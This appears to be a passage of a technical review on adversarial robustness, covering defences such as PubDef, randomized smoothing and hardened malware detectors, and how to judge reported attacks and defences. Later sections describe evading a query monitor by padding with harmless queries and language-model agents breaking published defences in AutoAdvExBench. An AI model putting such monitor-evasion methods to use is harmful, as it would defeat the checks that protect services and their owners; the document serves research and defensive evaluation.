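Training a model against attacks that take a single gradient step saves computing, but *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that it can leave the model vulnerable to other attacks. An Inception-v3 network trained this way on ImageNet misclassified 22.0% of ordinary pictures and 26.6% under a white-box single-step attack. The error rate rose to 36.3% when the same kind of attack was transferred from another network, and to 64.8% under a white-box attack that first took a small random step.

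Training had bent the loss function sharply around each picture, so the gradient there pointed in a poor direction for an attack. The model had learned to weaken the attack rather than to resist strong ones. A transfer attacker doesn't use the target's gradient, so is unaffected.

*Ensemble adversarial training* fixes this by taking some of the training examples from other models whose parameters stay fixed, so the model being trained can't influence how strong those examples are. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on Inception-ResNet-v2 against 20 transfer attacks from models not used in training, with a max-norm budget of 16/256.

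| Training | Error without attack | Error under the worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 44.4% |
| Single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 27.0% |

The gain came with little loss of ordinary accuracy, but stronger white-box attacks still worked. Single-step training has since improved but remains far from solving the problem. A small network trained with *SORA* (2026), a recent version, was 57.3% accurate on a 100-class subset of ImageNet without an attack and 18.6% accurate under attack with a budget of 8/255.

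### PubDef: a defence against public surrogates

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, took the idea further by training only against the attackers they considered most likely. They assume that the attacker uses public models as surrogates, cannot train a private one, and cannot run a long series of queries. The defense also requires the owner to keep the model's parameters secret.

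PubDef groups public models by how they were trained: normally, against max-norm attacks, against Euclidean attacks, or against ordinary corruptions such as blur. The owner picks one model from each available group, attacks it in advance, and trains on the results. Variety mattered more than the number of models on CIFAR-10, where leaving out the Euclidean or the corruption group lowered accuracy under attack by about 30 points, while using all 24 public models instead of four raised it by only about one point.

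The next table gives accuracy without an attack, then under the most damaging of 264 transfer attacks (11 methods on each of 24 public models). The adversarially trained models were the most robust public models with the same design as PubDef's.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3%, 0.0% | 81.5%, 0.0% | 80.4%, 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3%, 68.8% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 63.0%, 36.2% |
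| PubDef | 96.1%, 88.6% | 76.2%, 50.8% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

PubDef was trained against only three or four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy was 1.7 to 7.6 percentage points lower under the worst of the remaining attacks than under the ones used in training, so the protection carried over well to other public surrogates and other methods of attacking them.

PubDef keeps more ordinary accuracy than adversarial training because it is designed to resist only the kinds of altered picture that attacks on public models produce, rather than every alteration within the budget. The decision boundary can stay close to the original picture in other directions, where an attacker with better information will find it. A white-box attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of Square Attack reduced it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained model.

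Sitawarin and colleagues therefore recommend combining PubDef with defences against queries. With input noise of 0.02, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy under the same Square Attack, slightly more than the adversarially trained model with the same noise (78.9%). But attackers can undo some of the noise's protection by averaging the answers to repeated queries. Sitawarin and colleagues also do not claim that PubDef resists an attacker with enough money to collect data and train a private surrogate.

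PubDef's advantage on ImageNet may also have shrunk. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has about the same ordinary accuracy as PubDef and keeps 62.1% accuracy under attacks that use its own gradients. But it is a much larger network than PubDef's ResNet-50, so PubDef may still suit owners who need a small model. PubDef's designers also estimate that training it for 50 rounds takes about half as much computing as adversarial training.

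### Certificates from random noise

Adversarial training and PubDef are *empirical* defences, which means known attacks fail against them but a better one might succeed. A *certified* defence proves that no change below a stated size can alter the label of a particular input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a proof for a network of any design.

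A smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. Suppose the network gives the leading class to at least a share p_A of all possible noisy copies, and any other class to at most a share p_B. The label then stays the same for every change with a Euclidean norm below

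R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the normal distribution into the point below which that share lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Half the distribution lies below 0, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, and 99% lies below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326.

For example, take σ = 0.25 and a lower bound of 99% on the leading class. The other classes share the remaining 1%, so none of them can have more than 1%, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. The certified radius is

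R = (0.25/2) × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 0.58

The worst case for the owner is a flat boundary directly in the path of the attacker's change. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, that boundary must be 2.326 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.58. The attacker has to move the input that far before half the copies fall on the wrong side. This calculation doesn't depend on what the attacker knows or how many queries they make, so the certificate holds against both white-box and black-box attackers.

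The owner can't test every possible noisy copy, so they estimate p_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Classifying a picture without certifying it took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. In these 2019 tests with a ResNet-50, noise of 0.25 gave 67% ordinary accuracy, and 49% of pictures had a correct label with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Noise of 1.0 gave 44% ordinary accuracy, and only 12% of pictures had a correct label with a certified radius of at least 3.0.

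A radius of 0.58 is also small. Within it, an attacker can change one colour value by 148 steps out of 255, or all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture by less than half a step each. Changing every value by the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 gives a Euclidean norm of about 6.1, more than ten times the radius. Turning a black patch of 10 by 10 pixels white gives a norm of about 17. The certificate therefore doesn't cover stickers and other visible patches, or malware files rewritten by their authors.

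### Malware detectors with a guarantee

Since the size of a change matters little for malware, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, limit the direction in which the attacker can move instead. Their design has two parts:

- **Features that the attacker can only increase.** Adding sections to a program is easy, for example, but removing them without the source code is hard.
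- **A monotonic classifier.** Its malware score never falls when a feature rises.

Suppose the score is twice the number of sections plus the number of imported functions, and the detector flags anything above 20. A malicious program with 6 sections and 10 imported functions scores 22. Adding sections or imported functions only raises the score, so the detector will still flag the program. The guarantee would fail if the score also depended on the *proportion* of a certain byte, since an attacker can lower that by adding other bytes.

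The guarantee depends on the owner's list of what attackers can do. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features by hand and assumed the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. An attacker who has it could remove imported functions and lower the score. The owner would also have to check that no automatic tool can lower any feature, and repeat the check as tools improve.

The researchers ran eight black-box attacks on 200 malware samples that each detector had caught. They measured ordinary detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious program higher than a random harmless one (50% for guessing).

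| Classifier using the 40 features | AUC | Samples that no attack got past the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted decision trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |

The certificate lowers AUC by 16 to 21 points, which is probably too much for a monotonic detector to serve as an antivirus product's only check. It also added almost no protection in this test, because the choice of features had already stopped nearly every attack. It would help more against an attack designed for these features, but the study did not try one. Gimenez and colleagues think the random forest offers the best compromise, though it has no guarantee.

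A less strict method from the same paper, ERDALT, learns from examples of attacks how to combine features so that the attacker can't lower them. For example, an attacker who replaces one file-opening function with an equivalent one lowers the count of the first, but not the total for both. With a standard set of several thousand features, ERDALT reached an AUC of 93.0% and resisted the attacks on 96.0% of samples. Adversarial training was about equally robust, with an AUC of up to 97.6%. In practice, ERDALT's robustness isn't certified, because its examples may not include everything an attacker can do.

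### REPLICANT: hardening with a learned attacker

Adversarial training for malware detectors needs strong attacks that keep the program working. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) uses reinforcement learning to produce them. Its attacker learns a general policy for choosing which harmless code to add to an Android app and when to submit the result to the detector. It trains on a surrogate model, then receives only the target's labels and may submit each app up to 20 times.

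The targets were seven kinds of Android malware detector, each with three sets of features. The apps came from Hypercube, a collection of 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. Across 1,764 combinations of surrogate and target, REPLICANT evaded detection 78.8% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier Android attack. When the surrogate differed from the target in design, features and training period, it still succeeded 73.0% of the time. The researchers calculated how each piece of code would change the features, so the success rate with working apps could be lower, as it was for the Windows malware that Digregorio and colleagues modified.

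One experiment hardened all seven detectors, using one set of features. For each detector, it trained a new white-box version of REPLICANT against the detector, added all the successful examples to the detector's training data, retrained the detector, and repeated this 15 times. Over a three-year test, the success rate of attackers trained before the hardening fell from 99.9% to 0.1% for the white-box version and from 93.9% to 0.4% for the label-only version.

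Attacks aimed at the hardened detectors test them more severely. The researchers also hardened detectors with APG, an older attack that always adds whichever piece of code lowers the score most. The table gives average white-box success rates.

| Hardened with | REPLICANT's success | APG's success |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Hardening with REPLICANT at first made the detectors worse at recognising ordinary malware. In the first month, it lowered their average F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8. Over three years, the hardened detectors averaged 29.5, slightly above the original detectors' 26.7. Both averages are low because malware changes and the detectors were not retrained.

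### Does hardening carry over to other attackers?

Hardening detectors with REPLICANT also protected them fairly well against APG on average, but hardening with APG did not protect them as well against REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the variety of attacks used in hardening. REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns, whereas APG makes the same choices every time and so exposes the detector to only a narrow range of attacks. Some detectors remained vulnerable to APG even after hardening with REPLICANT. On one of them, HCC, REPLICANT then succeeded only 18.2% of the time, but APG still succeeded 51.2% of the time.

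REPLICANT and APG also chose from the same pieces of code, and protection was much weaker when the attacker had new ones. In another test, the researchers hardened the detectors using half of the pieces. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time with that same half and 91.3% with all of them. A hardened detector may therefore resist a new way of choosing among familiar changes but still fail against unfamiliar changes. *CARE* (2024) similarly warns that adversarial training usually targets one type of attack, guarantees nothing against others, and can even make a model more vulnerable to them. The Go programs that lost to new opponents after nine rounds of defence had much the same problem.

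Ordinary updates can also weaken the protection. When McFadden and colleagues retrained the hardened detectors each month on new apps, average F1 over three years rose from 29.5 to 47.9, but the success rate of the old white-box attackers rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding one round of attacks to each monthly update kept that rate at 0.6%, with an average F1 of 49.0. An owner therefore has to harden the detector again with each update, and train it on new kinds of app changes as attackers find them.

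## How can one tell whether a reported attack or defence is as good as it looks?

Published figures can mislead even when they are correct. An attack may look strong because researchers compared it with weak alternatives or left its failures out of the average, and a defence may do so because nobody tested it with a suitable attack. Several groups have checked for these problems by rerunning published methods under different conditions.

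### Giving every attack the same information

Extra information should never make an attacker worse off, because the attacker can ignore it. Suya and colleagues found a setting in which published methods failed this check. They ran targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers that returned only the top label and its score, with a limit of 100,000 queries. They adapted Square Attack to start from a picture of the target class, as the earlier attack by Ilyas and colleagues does. The adapted version did much better than that earlier attack as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly did better than the adapted version.

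Anyone who compared only the two attacks that use the score would have reported a large advance and missed the stronger attack, which does not use it. A better method could probably still gain something from one score, because at 10,000 queries the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw all the scores almost always succeeded.

A second experiment concerned ODS-RGF, an attack by Tashiro and colleagues that uses the gradients of surrogate models to choose which directions to test on the target. Tashiro and colleagues had compared it with Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates and used them in the simplest possible way, trying a transfer attack first and then running Square Attack only on the pictures where the transfer attack failed.

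| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attempt, then Square Attack | Four | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF appeared to halve the number of queries, but the simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF. Most of the original advantage therefore came from having surrogates rather than from the new way of using them. Hybrid Batch Attacks had already described the combination before ODS-RGF appeared.

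### Counting steps or minutes

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of gradient steps, often 10 for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones, but an attacker has no reason to stop there. Suya and colleagues ran 11 targeted attacks on the network DenseNet-201, first for 100 steps each and then for 30 minutes per batch of five images.

After equal numbers of steps, SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead of MIDI-FGSM. But MIDI-FGSM is nearly twice as fast, and it came out ahead when both attacks had equal time. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, which still took less time than 40 steps of Admix-FGSM, a slower attack.

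The same reversal can happen with query-based attacks. In an untargeted label-only test, an attack based on Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model to choose each query, beat RayS when few queries were allowed, but RayS was far ahead when the researchers compared computing time on the attacker's machine.

Giving attacks equal time does not guarantee a fair comparison. Zheng and colleagues found that several momentum attacks worked best with 10 steps and got worse with more, because old gradients built up and pushed the changes to the input in the wrong direction. Reducing the step size largely fixed this, so a fair comparison needs settings that suit the time each attack is given.

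A transfer attacker also has difficulty knowing when to stop. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately, but success on the target kept rising long afterwards. On one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, even though the attack kept improving on the surrogates. A researcher who reports the best result from any step uses information that a real attacker would not have.

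These transfer tests used only 100 pictures, so a measured success rate of 80% could be off by eight percentage points. The large changes are therefore more trustworthy than the small differences between attacks.

Easy targets also hide differences between attacks. In an untargeted test on Inception-v3, Square Attack's first query, made before the attack had received any feedback, succeeded about 35% of the time. On an adversarially trained network, by contrast, the best and worst transfer attacks differed by about 30 points.

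### What a common test adds

BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, removes some of these differences by running 29 query-based and 30 transfer attacks through shared code. It includes 14,950 evaluations, each of one attack on one target model under one set of conditions. Transfer attacks account for 13,332 of these, score-based attacks for 988 and label-only attacks for 630.

The benchmark tests competing attacks on the same pictures, with the same budgets and query limits. To check whether their choice of pictures mattered, Zheng and colleagues drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with one picture from each class. The attacks ranked in the same order on all five sets. Results for individual pictures varied widely, but the variation mostly averaged out over a whole set.

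The rankings still group together attackers with different resources. MCG, the top score-based attack, and CISA, the top label-only attack, both use surrogates, whereas Square Attack and RayS do not. Suya and colleagues' experiment suggests that trying a transfer attack first could close much of that gap.

BlackboxBench also covers only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, not malware, network traffic or physical objects, and it limits changes by the max norm or the Euclidean norm. Its score-based attacks receive every score, so it does not test the common case in which a service returns only the top few. None of its defences monitors queries, and it does not count flagged queries separately. It is a good guide to which attack is more efficient against an isolated image classifier, but it gives little evidence about which would work best on a platform that suspends accounts.

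### Averages that leave out failures

BlackboxBench, like many studies, averages the number of queries over successful attacks only. This can make a weaker attack look better. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50 of 100 inputs, using 100 queries on each. Attack B succeeds on the same 50 inputs with 100 queries each, and on 40 more with 1,000 each. B's average is

(50 × 100 + 40 × 1,000) / 90 = 500

A's average is only 100, although B does everything A does and also solves 40 harder inputs. Dividing each average by the success rate, as Zheng and colleagues do when they compare how hard different models are to attack, does not correct this, since it gives 200 for A and about 556 for B.

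One remedy is to compare attacks only on inputs where both succeed. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) also reports average query counts for the images on which NES, the weakest attack in the comparison, succeeded. In one test, the Bandits attack needed an average of 1,877 queries over all its successes but 520 on those easier images. *Prior Convictions* (2018), which introduced Bandits, makes a similar comparison with NES.

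In the example, this method gives A and B the same average of 100, which is fairer but leaves out the 40 inputs on which only B succeeded. A plot of success rate against the number of queries, like the one in *Square Attack*, keeps all the information. A and B would both be at 50% after 100 queries, but after 1,000 queries A would still be at 50% and B would have reached 90%.

### Models that only hide their gradients

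A defence may withstand an attack only because the attack was unsuitable. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year and whose developers claimed they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partially.

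A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so the best white-box attack should do at least as much damage as any black-box attack. If a black-box attack does more damage than the white-box attacks tested, the white-box test was too weak.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. A slight change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The designers combined this with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack, with a max-norm budget of about 8/255. But a transfer attack, using images made to fool an ordinary adversarially trained model, reduced accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the defence's true white-box accuracy had to be lower than 80%.

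Athalye and colleagues then kept the encoding when running the model but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding, so adding the encoding had made the model weaker.

This is one reason to include a black-box attack in a standard set. AutoAttack, for example, includes Square Attack, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes. But a black-box attack can also outperform a white-box attack because the white-box attack was too short or badly tuned, so after a surprising result, evaluators should run a better white-box test before concluding that the gradients are hidden.

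A defence may still be weak when black-box attacks succeed less often than gradient-based ones. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 24.3% for Square Attack and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, compared with 31.2% to 37.2% for gradient-based attacks, and treats this as evidence of genuine robustness. The black-box attacks may instead have done worse because they were poorly suited to the defence. The test also included an attack designed to get around hidden gradients, but limited it to at most 50 queries, whereas Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps.

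Athalye and colleagues list four other warning signs:

- A single gradient step works better than many small ones.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger perturbation budget does not increase success.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still sometimes fails.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that a defence showing none of the five signs is not necessarily sound, because the signs do not cover every way of hiding gradients. They were responding to researchers who had begun to treat the absence of all five as proof.

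### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

A better test is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is complete, knowing fully how it works. One of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each picture. Under its designers' strongest attack, the model was still 32.8% accurate, and they said that attacking a wider range of random choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and accuracy fell to zero.

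Zheng and colleagues tested AAA with existing attacks and called it an "ideal" lightweight defence, but later attacks that alternated the direction of their search did far better against it.

Even researchers who test their own defences with adaptive attacks may not try hard enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 published defences whose designers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked on all 13, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated.

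*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences without help. One agent broke 13% of the real defences and 75% of simplified, homework-style ones. A stronger model broke 21% of the real defences. Those figures date from March 2025, so current agents can probably break more. Automated attempts could become an easy first test of a new defence, though a failed attempt would be only weak evidence that the defence works.

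When testers use several attacks, they should count an input as safe only if all of them fail on it. Suppose one attack fools the model on half of the inputs and a second fools it on the other half. Each leaves the model with 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both will always succeed.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing defences, also recommends reporting the model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, including false alarms if the defence is a detector. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most tests in that newer field still use a fixed attack and do not report false alarms. A defence that stops 95% of attacks is little use if it also blocks 40% of legitimate actions.

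### How much should a test let the attacker do?

Eykholt and colleagues think the demand for adaptive attacks has had a harmful side effect. Researchers commonly let the attacker query the model freely and without penalty, and consider the model apart from the system around it. This makes attacks easy to publish and defences hard to publish, because a defence fails if any one attack succeeds against it. Eykholt and colleagues counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and only four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023.

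An attack's success rate against an ordinary classifier doesn't show how often it would succeed before being detected. In one experiment, Square Attack defeated an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in all 100 trials, after an average of 63 queries. When the Blacklight detector checked each query against the previous 50, only 24 of the 100 attacks succeeded before it raised an alarm.

An attacker could get around this by sending harmless pictures between attack queries, so that the earlier attack queries dropped out of the monitor's memory. With enough harmless pictures, attacks on an adversarially trained version of the model nearly always succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the attacker must pay for the extra queries and guess how many queries the monitor stores. A real service could also store far more than 50 queries. But their test did not include the 2023 attack that defeated Blacklight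 by using its refusals as feedback, so it probably makes monitoring look stronger than it is.

Tests that assume a strong attacker give the owner a safer bound on the model's robustness. A model that withstands an attacker who knows its design and training method will also withstand one who knows less, so the owner does not have to rely on those details staying secret. Athalye and colleagues therefore want tests to give the attacker at least that knowledge, along with the ability to send queries. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. A test can reasonably include a limit on queries, however, if the owner actually enforces it.

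A defence that fails against an attacker with full access may still stop an outsider, just as most of the traffic-sign attacks that worked in laboratories failed on commercial cars. An attack's success is therefore weaker evidence of a practical threat when it relies on generous assumptions about the attacker, even though the same assumptions make a defence's success more convincing.

### What a report should state

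To let readers judge a result, a report on an attack or defence should state:

- what the attacker knew about the model and any defence, and what each query returned
- what data and surrogates the attacker had, and how closely they matched the target's training data
- the perturbation budget and how the researchers measured it
- whether the attack was targeted or untargeted
- the total number of queries and the number flagged, with success rates at several query limits
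- the running time, including any time spent training surrogates
- how many inputs the attack failed on, and whether the averages include them
- which adaptive attacks the researchers tried on a defence, and how long they ran them
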